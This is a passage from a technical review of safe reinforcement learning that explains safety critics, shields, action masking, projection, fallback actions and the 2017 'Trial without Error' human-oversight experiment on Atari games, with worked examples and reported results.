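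Srinivasan and colleagues split training into two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from them. In the second, the agent learns the real task with the critic screening its actions. At each step the program samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and picks among the rest in proportion to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If every action is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. During practice the program deliberately picks actions just under the threshold, because those reveal most about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

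The default discount was 0.7 and the default threshold was 0.1. With these settings, a perfect critic would block the last six actions before a certain failure, because 0.7⁶ is 0.118, and allow the seventh from last, because 0.7⁷ is 0.082.

A simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, then learned to walk at 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time, while an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it least often with the critic, but the unconstrained agent reached a better score. All these figures come from the second phase, so they exclude failures during the practice phase, which lasted between 50,000 and a million steps. Training the critic involves those failures. They do little harm in a simulator,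 but a critic for a physical robot would also require them, whether in simulation or on the robot itself.

For Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the agent into obstacles before training and used the recordings to pretrain the critic. In one task, the agent had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. The recordings for that task contained 20,000 transitions, 363 of which showed a violation. The method still did well with 1,000 transitions, but it did worse with fewer and much worse without any pretraining.

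A task policy then proposes actions to earn reward. When the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds the threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and acts only to lower the critic's estimate. This helps with the momentum problem because escaping danger often takes several coordinated actions, and a filter that only rejects bad proposals doesn't plan them.

Thananjeyan and colleagues' method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. One competitor, Srinivasan and colleagues' method, had the same recordings and the same kind of critic, so the advantage came mostly from how each method used the critic's warnings. The ratio can also rise because the agent succeeds more often, so a ratio 20 times as high does not mean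 one-twentieth as many violations.

The most informative result is when the violations happened. In the maze task, 83–86% of them came after the recovery policy had taken control, as did 95–98% in the block task. In these cases the critic had flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak. Late flags are counted as recovery failures, so the results can't separate the two causes. On the surgical robot, none of the violations came during recovery, so the critic had missed the danger. A lower threshold might help in the maze, but the robot evidently needed a better critic.

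The maze settings make late alarms plausible. The discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so even a perfect critic would flag only the last two actions before a certain collision. The longest warning in any task was eight actions, in a version of the block task with a moving obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold for the best ratio, and an earlier alarm would probably have reduced the number of successes.

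Bharadhwaj and colleagues, with neither a practice phase nor recordings, let the agent fail during training and made the critic overestimate risk on purpose. They add a term to its loss:

α · (average Q_risk for recorded actions − average Q_risk for actions the current policy would choose)

Minimising this raises risk estimates for actions the policy favours and lowers them for actions in the record. The two effects cancel for actions that the policy favours about as often as they appear in the record. If the policy favours an action the agent has rarely tried, the estimate rises and the agent treats that action as dangerous. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

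The agent resamples up to 100 times to find an action whose predicted probability of failure is below a threshold, and otherwise takes the least risky one it found. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the failure rate the designer will accept and V is the recent average failure rate. When V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative. No probability can be below a negative number, so the agent takes the least risky sample at every step until V falls below χ.

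In five simulated tasks, including navigation, pushing a block and walking, this method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. With χ set to 0, there were still quite a few failures early on because the critic was not yet accurate. The average fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps.

### Grouping actions by similarity

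*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a method that uses no recursion. The agent first explores unprotected for 500 to 1,000 episodes. ADVICE labels a state–action pair unsafe if the next state ends the episode in failure, and safe if the pair opens an episode or leads to full or partial completion of the task. It leaves out all other pairs as inconclusive.

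A neural network called a contrastive autoencoder then compresses each labelled pair into a short list of numbers h. For two pairs i and j, part of its loss is

L = y‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² + (1 − y) · max(0, m − ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²)

where y is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ. Matching pairs move together, and differing pairs move apart until the squared distance between them reaches the margin m. To judge a new proposal, the program finds its nearest labelled neighbours and allows it if enough of them are safe, say 8 out of 10. The required number changes with the agent's recent accidents. If a proposal fails, the program tries a grid of alternatives and executes the passing one with the highest estimated reward. If nothing passes, it executes the original proposal, a weak default for a safety device.

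ADVICE had about 50% fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, which included conservative safety critics. That is a good result given that it needs no cost signal or knowledge of the environment. But its unsafe labels look only one step ahead. In the wall example, the decision to keep driving with three steps left would be labelled inconclusive and left out of the training set. ADVICE could still block it if the learned representation placed "fast and near the wall" close to the recorded crashes, but the loss doesn't require this, and it becomes less likely as the delay grows. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of loss to single observations, also labelled by whether the state itself is safe.

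### Shields computed from a known model

If an engineer knows the probability P(s,a,s′) of every outcome of every action, a program can compute the risk and doesn't need to learn it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the lowest achievable risk β in each state. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s,a,s′) β(s′)

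The equation has no discount, and its minimum assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. With three steps left before the wall, braking has a risk of 0 and driving on has a risk of 1, so any threshold in between blocks driving on while braking can still prevent a crash. The usual way to solve the equation starts with an estimate of 0 for every safe state and repeats the calculation. The estimates approach the true risk from below, so stopping early understates the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that always return an upper bound on the risk.

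All this requires a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, assumes that the designer has already built an abstraction of the environment. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model from a grid-world simulator with a single function call. This is the most favourable case because the simulator is the environment. A car on a real road has no simulator that matches its environment exactly.

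Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write that a shield enforces safety "within the assumed model", so its guarantee can fail when the model is wrong. Suppose the model assumes a car can stop in three steps, but rain makes it four. With four steps left, the shield allows the car to drive on, and it crashes even though the safety proof is valid for the model. This will happen every time under those conditions, because more computation can't correct an error in the model.

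Even with a correct model, a limit on risk is harder to enforce than a ban. A common kind of shield blocks any action that is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck and colleagues show that this gives no guarantee about overall risk. If the shield tolerates one extra percentage point of risk per step, a policy that uses the full allowance for 100 steps fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

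They also prove that no shield can both keep every policy within a risk limit and leave every safe policy alone. In a car version of their proof, the car reaches one of two junctions with equal probability, each junction has a shortcut that ends in a crash, and the risk limit is 50%. A driver who would take the shortcut at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but a driver who would take it at either always crashes. The shield sees only the junction the car has reached, so it can't tell these drivers apart. If it allows both shortcuts, the driver who always crashes exceeds the limit, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a driver who was within the limit.

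The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the dilemma by making the agent commit in advance. Each state has a risk budget, and with every action the agent declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average over those states can't exceed the current budget, and no state can get less than its minimum β. Before reaching the junctions, the driver declares a budget of 100% for one and 0% for the other, which averages to 50%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best such policy comes as close as desired to the best safe policy. However, the learning problem is larger because the agent has to learn how to allocate risk as well as how to drive.

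### What the learned methods can and cannot promise

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a safety theorem for a learned critic. It assumes that the critic is exactly right, that its training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later, and that any action that can directly cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the driver who cuts across the verge and hits someone once in a hundred times.

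They also assume that in every non-failure state, the agent has some action that can lead to another non-failure state. A car at full speed one step from the wall has no such action. Strictly, the theorem therefore covers only harms that the agent can still avoid at the last moment, not the delayed harms that make a critic necessary. Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the analysis, not in the experiments, so the measured fall rates are better evidence.

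In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' paper, the bound on the failure rate after each policy update contains a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound is then informative only if successive policies are nearly identical or the critic's overestimate is large enough to offset the term.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to keep a model's guarantee while asking for less of the model:

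- *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a safety proof with unknown parameters, such as a braking force. The agent narrows them down from observations as it acts, and the shield keeps track of a remaining safety budget.
- *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes cautious maps of safe actions from data, for environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. It separates growing the safe region from certifying it, and only certified maps reach the agent.
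- Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, check several steps ahead and, when they find a danger, simulate which safe route earns the most reward. In grid worlds, a short look ahead was often enough to find the best path. The hard guarantee still rests on a safety model and a fallback controller that someone supplies.
- Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, learn a linear model of how the system moves and use it to check several steps ahead. They report significantly fewer violations than earlier methods in high-dimensional tasks, at no cost in performance.

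Other shields, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, re-estimate the whole model during training. All of these shields still require the designer to assume something about the environment's form, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption. A plain safety critic requires much weaker assumptions but provides little guarantee of safety.

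### How small miss rates add up

Training runs are long, so even a very accurate predictor can let through several accidents. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action 100,000 times, and the predictor has an independent 0.01% chance of missing each one. The expected number of accidents is 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The chance of no accidents is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of no accidents, the miss rate has to be about 1 in 10 million.

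Nobody can verify such a rate with an ordinary test set. If a predictor catches all of n dangerous examples, we can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/n. The recordings for Recovery RL's surgical robot contained 649 violations. A perfect score on that many independent examples would still be compatible with a miss rate of 0.46%, or 460 accidents in 100,000 dangerous proposals. Showing a rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million dangerous examples without a miss.

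Even with a correct model, failures can add up over many episodes if the designer accepts some risk. A shield that guarantees at most a 1% chance of failure per episode still permits an average of 100 failures in 10,000 episodes. Only a limit of zero avoids this, but in an environment with any randomness, that limit may block nearly every action.

Assuming that misses are independent overstates the predictor's reliability in one respect. Real misses cluster, because a model that misjudges one state tends to misjudge similar states. If a route through those states earns extra reward, the agent will learn to take it, and the predictor's miss rate on the actions the agent proposes will rise above its miss rate in the test.

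## How is the agent held to permissible actions while it learns?

A predictor only labels actions, so another part of the program has to act on the labels. It can remove blocked actions before the policy chooses, which is called masking, or let the policy choose freely and then change the choice, by replacement or projection. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing methods into these three groups. The safety checks it surveys are exact. They come from a model of the system, and they may block a safe action but never pass an unsafe one. The same methods can use a learned predictor, but it also passes some unsafe actions, and most experiments comparing the methods have used exact checks.

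### Masking the policy's choice

A policy network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities, π(a|s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b). To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a huge negative number such as −10⁸. Its probability drops to practically zero and the others grow in proportion:

π′(a|s) = f(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b f(s,b) π(b|s)

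Suppose the car is near the right edge, and its policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 to steering right, 0.3 to going straight and 0.2 to steering left. The predictor blocks the right turn, so its probability becomes 0. The other two add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.6 for going straight and 0.4 for steering left.

It is harder to tell whether the agent can still learn correctly from actions it chose this way. After an action with return G, a policy-gradient method moves the logits in the direction G · ∇log π(a|s). If the car went straight and G = 1, the masked probabilities give a step of (0, 0.4, −0.4) for right, straight and left. The unmasked probabilities give (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which also lowers the logit for the blocked right turn.

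Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that the masked update follows a valid policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy π′ is differentiable and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The proof doesn't require the mask to be correct. If the mask wrongly blocks an action, the agent still follows a valid gradient, but towards the best policy that never takes that action.

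If every action earns the same return, there is nothing to learn and the average step should be zero. The masked probabilities give 0.6 × (0, 0.4, −0.4) + 0.4 × (0, −0.6, 0.6) = 0. A program that samples from the masked policy but computes the step from the unmasked one gets an average of (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) instead, so it keeps changing the policy. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In their experiments it earned about as much reward as proper masking, and more on the smallest map, but the policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, naive masking took 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for proper masking.

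A learned predictor may change between when the agent acts and when the program trains on the record. If the predictor then blocks an action it had permitted, that action's log-probability would be around −10⁸, enough for one record to dominate a whole batch. The program should therefore store the mask it used when the agent acted. Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) do this in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines*, with masks computed from hand-written scheduling constraints.

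### What masking does to learning, and what happens without the mask

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a small strategy game where a worker gathers resources. Their mask was an exact rule for which units could act and which could be attacked. It didn't cover the other parts of a command, so some invalid commands still got through. A random choice of unit is valid one time in eight on a map of 4 × 4 squares, but only about one time in 300 on a 24 × 24 map.

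The masked agent reached a return of 40 on every map and found its first reward within 0.08% of the training steps. Agents that were instead penalised for invalid commands never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 gave a return of 40, but a penalty of 1 gave 0, apparently because the larger penalty discouraged the agent from trying anything. Ali and colleagues saw a similar contrast in scheduling, where a masked agent found the optimal schedule within 400 episodes and a penalised one never did.

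Zabounidis and colleagues give a more recent explanation of this gap in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An agent in a dungeon game needs the command "descend", which works only on a staircase. Before the agent has found one, every attempt to descend fails and the update lowers that action's logit. The network uses the same parameters in all states, so the logit also falls on staircases the agent hasn't reached. If the updates in visited states have lowered the logit there by a total of K, the probability of descending when the agent first reaches a staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions. In Craftax, which has 43 actions, this probability fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. An exact mask prevented this because a masked action gets no gradient.

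For the same reason, though, the masked agent has little chance to learn which actions to avoid on its own. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. On the largest map, about 150 commands per episode, out of at most 200, selected an invalid unit. They took these results as a sign that useful behaviour survives, and it does compared with the penalised agents. But the results would not be encouraging if those 150 commands had been dangerous rather than just futile.

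### Masking in Q-learning

In Q-learning the program has to apply the mask in two places. One is the choice of action: the agent takes the permitted action with the highest value, and when it explores it picks at random among the permitted ones. The other is easier to forget. The update target contains the value of the best next action, and that maximum should also cover only permitted actions:

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over every a′ with f(s′,a′) = 1

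Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the next state offers actions valued at 10, 4 and 3, but the predictor blocks the first. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Without the mask, it would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which includes a return the agent can't collect. The 10 may also be a poor estimate, because the agent never executes the blocked action and so never corrects its value.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) uses a small example with a known safety constraint to show how masking only the agent's choices can lower its return. One branch leads to an unsafe route worth 3 and a safe route worth 1. The other leads to a safe route worth 2. If the mask applies only to the agent's choices, the agent takes the first branch to reach the 3, finds that route blocked, and gets 1. If the mask also applies to the Q-learning target, the first branch is valued at 1, so the agent takes the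 second and gets 2.

The same mechanism spreads a learned predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly blocked the action worth 10, the target is 5.4 too low, and later updates pass the shortfall back to earlier states. The agent may then avoid a whole region because of one wrongly blocked action near its far end. Recomputing the mask for s′ with the latest predictor at every update lets the values recover once the predictor improves.

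Taking a maximum over permitted actions is hard when steering is continuous, though it is easy when there are only five settings. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) builds a behaviour policy into the target instead. Engineers write this policy by hand or derive it from a dataset to keep the agent within a predefined safe set of states. The policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must be random enough to explore.

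### Resampling and replacement

When a program can't list all the actions in advance, it can check only the action the policy proposes. In resampling, the program rejects a blocked proposal and draws another from the same policy, up to some limit. If a share P of the policy's probability lies on permitted actions, it takes 1/P draws on average to find one, and the chance of finding none in n draws is (1 − P)ⁿ. With P = 0.01 and 100 draws, that chance is about 37%. Resampling therefore works worst when the policy puts nearly all its probability on dangerous actions.

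In replacement, the program swaps a blocked proposal for a backup action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backup: a random draw from the permitted actions and a fixed failsafe such as braking. Two other kinds are Politowicz and colleagues' steering rule, which flips the sign of a forbidden value, and Thananjeyan and colleagues' recovery policy. A program can also execute the permitted action closest to the proposal, a method called projection.

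These choices change what the agent ends up doing. For the policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the right turn blocked, the executed actions have these probabilities:

| Method | Right | Straight | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Resampling without a limit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement by a random permitted action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement by a fixed action (left) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
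| Projection to the closest permitted action | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Resampling gives the same behaviour as masking, but only masking also computes the probabilities the update needs. PPO scales each update by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Suppose the policy's probability of going straight rises from 0.3 to 0.54, while the total probability it gives to permitted actions rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The car goes straight 60% of the time both before and after, so the true ratio is 1, but a program that records the raw probabilities gets 1.8.

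In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) suspect an error of this kind in their own results. They trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to reach a target among up to 20 obstacles, using an exact collision check. PPO with resampling learned faster than plain PPO at first, then became unstable.

The evidence on replacing unsafe actions is conflicting. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, which covered stabilising a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. On Theile and colleagues' robot arm, it prevented every collision, but the agent learned hardly anything at first. Most of the agent's early proposals were unsafe and the backup action was to stay still, so the arm presumably spent much of its early training not moving. Both groups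 used exact checks. A backup action that moves the task forward, or at least varies, is probably worth the effort to design.

### Projecting and mapping continuous actions

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, projection solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

ã = the â that minimises ‖a − â‖, subject to f(s,â) = 1

The problem has a simple answer when the predicted cost is a linear function of the action, c + g·a, and has to stay below a limit d. If the proposal exceeds the limit, the closest permitted action is

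ã = a − [(c + g·a − d) / ‖g‖²] g

Suppose the predicted cost is 0.2 − 0.5a, where negative values of a steer right, and the limit is 0.25. The proposal a = −0.3 has a cost of 0.35, which is 0.10 over the limit. The formula gives −0.3 + (0.10/0.25) × 0.5 = −0.1, where the cost is exactly 0.25. Theile and colleagues mention 2018 work in which Dalal and others learned a linear cost model of this kind and projected onto it.

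In general, the permitted set can be split into separate ranges. With an obstacle straight ahead, for example, the car can pass on either side, and a search that follows the slope of the predicted cost can get stuck between the two ranges of good steering values.

Projection also puts every corrected action on the boundary of the permitted set. That is harmless if the boundary is exact, but a learned predictor is likely to be least certain there, so projection tends to select the actions where a miss is most probable. Theile and colleagues had this problem with a hand-built but approximate feasibility check for a simulated aircraft. They had to require extra distance from obstacles and gentler turns before projection worked properly. With a learned predictor, an engineer could require corrected actions to meet a stricter threshold than the one that triggers the correction.

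Mapping avoids the boundary by changing which action each policy output stands for. Krasowski and colleagues propose the simplest version, in which the program scales the full range of actions down to the permitted range. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is permitted, an output of −0.8 becomes −0.4. The formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, so it can't handle a car that may turn left but not right unless the engineer excludes some permissible actions.

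Theile and colleagues train a neural network to do the mapping, taking the state and a list of numbers z as input and outputting an action. During pretraining, the program draws z at random, adds noise to the resulting actions, and uses the feasibility check to find which of them are permitted. It then adjusts the network until random values of z produce all permitted actions about equally often. Pretraining doesn't require acting in the environment, so the program can make up states, including dangerous ones. Afterwards, a second policy learns the task by choosing z. Two separate ranges of steering values can be next to each other in z, so a small change in the policy's output can take the car from one side of the obstacle to the other.

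On the robot arm, mapping and projection both learned much faster than plain PPO, and mapping had fewer violations. Adding a "stay still" backup to mapping removed the violations entirely and gave the best performance. In the aircraft task, mapping clearly outperformed projection. With a less accurate check that tested only 4 points along each planned path, mapping was barely better than an agent with no check, but testing more than 32 points added little. Mapping was also faster than projection at choosing an action on the arm, taking 1.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 7.2 for projection and 0.9 for the plain policy.

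These figures come from three training runs per method. The checks were supplied, and Theile and colleagues leave learned checks to future work. The mapping network is learned and sometimes outputs a forbidden action, so it doesn't guarantee safety.

### When every action is blocked

Sooner or later the predictor will block every action available in some state. Either the agent has no safe action left, or the predictor is wrong, for example because the blocking threshold is too low or the state is unlike its training data.

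A program that masks logits can fail badly when the predictor rules out every action. If the program sets every logit to −10⁸, softmax gives every action the same probability, and the agent acts at random in what may be the most dangerous state of the episode. If it uses −∞ instead, softmax divides zero by zero. Engineers have to check for an empty set of permitted actions and decide what should happen.

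If the predictor outputs a graded risk, the program can execute the lowest-risk action, as Srinivasan and colleagues and Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. The program can't rank actions if the predictor outputs only yes or no. In some settings, doing nothing is always possible. Ali and colleagues' scheduler assigns no new task, and the robot arm stays where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The program can also end the episode or call a person, if there is time.

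A better approach is to prepare a fallback before the agent runs out of permitted actions. In one scheme that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the program accepts an action only if it also has a plan of further actions leading to a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it finds no acceptable action at the next step, it carries out the rest of the previous plan. More generally, they show that the agent will always have a verified action if it starts in a verified state and every verified action leads only to states that have a verified action of their own. This guarantee requires a check with no misses. A learned predictor can imitate the check by also blocking actions whose predicted next state has no permitted action, but a single miss can leave the agent in a state without one.

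Q-learning also needs a rule for states where the predictor permits no action, because the maximum over an empty set is undefined. One option is to treat such a state as a failure and use the failure value in the target. The agent then learns to avoid these states, including any harmless ones where the predictor wrongly ruled out every action.

### What to record after a block

Suppose the car proposes −0.3, the program executes 0.3 instead, and the reward is 0. The agent has to learn from this step, but the proposed and executed actions differ. Krasowski and colleagues list four possibilities:

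| Name | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.3 | 0 |
| Adaption penalty | −0.3 | 0 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both | −0.3 and 0.3, in two records | with the penalty for −0.3, without it for 0.3 |

Recording the executed action is accurate, because steering 0.3 in this state did lead to s′. This suits off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that some other rule chose. On-policy methods such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the action, which isn't true of a replacement, so the proposed action is the more natural one to record for them. The replacement then counts as part of the environment. But the agent learns that steering to the right at the edge works out fine, which is true only while the program keeps correcting it.

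Some systems work around the mismatch between proposed and executed actions. Ali and colleagues have one agent for each workstation, and two agents may claim the same task even though each claim is valid alone. To resolve such conflicts, their program goes through the agents in random order, applies each choice to a copy of the factory, and recomputes the mask for the next agent. Before recording the resulting action, it calculates the probability that the agent's policy would choose it, which PPO needs. Theile and colleagues record only z, which the policy chose, so they don't need the final action's probability. A mask on discrete actions avoids the problem because the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

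The permissibility predictor has to learn from the executed action, whichever action the policy learns from. If a successful correction were recorded under the proposed action instead, the data would show that steering to the right at the edge was harmless. Enough of these records would teach the predictor to allow the action it has been blocking. If the policy and the predictor share a replay buffer, each record should therefore contain both the proposed and the executed action.

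A penalty for blocked proposals discourages the agent from making them, and it improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. For projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so a slight correction brings only a small penalty. Penalties are riskier with a learned predictor, because each wrong block also lowers the reward for a good action, and the agent may keep avoiding that action after the predictor stops blocking it. Huang and Ontañón's failed penalties suggest that the size of the penalty matters, although their agents had no mask. It seems sensible to start with a small penalty and apply it only when the predicted risk is well above the threshold.

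### Softer methods that change values

Some methods use the predictor to change what the agent learns while leaving every action available. Wrongly predicting that an action is impermissible then does less damage, but the method doesn't stop the agent from taking impermissible actions.

In *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin consider environments that reject forbidden actions, like a robot with a built-in motor limit. As with the refused commands in *Zork*, reward alone puts a rejected action's value only slightly below that of the best action, so they add a second loss to deep Q-learning that widens the gap. For each forbidden action a⁻, the loss enforces

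Q(s,a⁻) ≤ min Q(s,a) − m, over every valid action a

where the margin m was 0.1. Suppose the valid actions have values of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, and a forbidden one has 0.59. The limit is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the forbidden value is 0.29 too high, and the program squares this excess to get the loss. The forbidden action has to rank below even the worst valid action. Since the agent rarely knows which actions are valid in a new state, a learned classifier supplies the list.

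Seurin and colleagues tested this in a maze with 15 actions, of which only three worked in any given room. Plain deep Q-learning reached the exit about 20% of the time. With the extra loss, the agent found the exit much more reliably and tried fewer forbidden actions. In a text game with 46 commands, plain deep Q-learning solved the game in about half of the runs, and adding the loss again improved the results. The classifier was poor early in training, but this didn't hurt the agent, which supports using a soft method. In both tests, the environment rejected forbidden actions. The agent still tried them when it explored at random, so without that protection it would have carried them out.

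Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, trained a classifier to estimate ξ, the probability that a command is admissible, meaning that it can change the state of a text game. They compared three ways of using it, of which only the last leaves the set of actions alone:

- Dropout makes each command available with probability ξ, so even an unlikely command gets an occasional try.
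- Masking removes every command with ξ below a fixed threshold.
- An altered Q-learning target, r + γ[ξ max Q(h′,a′) + (1 − ξ)Q(h,a)], where h is the history so far and h′ the history one step later. If ξ is 0 and the reward is 0, the target is γ times the command's own current value, so repeated updates shrink it towards zero.

Jain and colleagues tested these methods in seven cooking games of increasing difficulty, with 8 to 295 commands. Gating alone helped only in the easiest game. It helped more when combined with score contextualisation, which gives the agent separate value estimates for different scores so that it can tell how far it has got. In the third game, this combination with masking came close to an agent that had the exact list of admissible commands. From the fourth game on, it sped up learning but did not change the final result. They attributed the remaining difficulty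 to exploration.

Masking did best of the three, with a threshold of 0.001. It removed a command only when the classifier assigned a probability of at least 99.9% that the command would do nothing. That suits a text game, but a predictor meant to prevent injuries would need a threshold close to 1, and neither of these experiments tested how well an agent learns with a threshold that high.

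## Can a classifier take over from a human who blocks dangerous actions?

Some dangers are hard to write down as a rule but easy for a person to recognise. A person can watch the agent and block each dangerous action before it reaches the environment. These decisions provide labelled examples of dangerous actions without letting the harm happen. But nobody can watch the tens of millions of steps in a long training run. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier trained on a few hours of these decisions could take over from the person.

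### The 2017 experiment

The agents learned three Atari video games from the screen. At each frame, a human overseer looked at the game and at the agent's proposed action. If the overseer judged the action catastrophic, the program executed a safe one instead and gave the agent a penalty in place of the reward. "Catastrophic" meant unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training, so ordinary bad play didn't count. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose one for each game:

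| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same action went ahead without the shot |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1, mainly by touching the pursuing Coyote | The agent chose again |

For about 4.5 hours, one researcher oversaw a slowed-down game, watching every frame, while the program stored the state, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network classifier to predict the overseer's decision from the image and the action. They started with a very low blocking threshold and raised it until the agent could learn the game. The classifier then took over the blocking for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

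They compared this agent with one that had no oversight and one that received only penalties. The penalised agent had the same human overseer at first, but afterwards the program let its catastrophic actions through and penalised them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any total reward the agent could get in an episode, so the agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.

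### What the classifier blocked

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The classifier there failed in unusual situations that the agent reached. In all three games, blocking did not seem to slow learning, and the blocked agents generally scored better than the penalised ones.

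Label quality mattered a lot. An earlier Road Runner classifier had allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000-frame training set and retrained it, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

They also tested whether the Pong classifier, trained while one agent played, would work for other agents. It blocked every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and by an agent that used a different learning algorithm, and all of them still mastered the game. It also worked for an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This was the hardest test, because an agent that has learned to avoid the zone rarely gives the classifier anything to block. But the forbidden zone in Pong is a very simple concept, and they ran no comparable test for the more varied deaths in Road Runner.

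### Why the penalised agent kept causing catastrophes

The penalised agent soon had far fewer catastrophes than the agent without oversight, but its rate never seemed to reach zero in any of the games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still proposed a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. One possible cause was chance, because the agent picks its actions at random from the policy's probabilities. Another was that continued training was changing the policy for the worse. They switched each off in turn and counted the attempts per episode:

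| | Training continues | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while training continued, but stopping the training did. They concluded that the agent was forgetting how bad the catastrophes were, and had to cause one occasionally to relearn this. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. With swings that large, the zero in the table presumably depends partly on when they stopped the training.

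The classifier did not have this problem because its training ended before it took over. It had to stay in place for the whole run because the agent never became safe enough to act without it.

### Catastrophes that can be averted at the last moment

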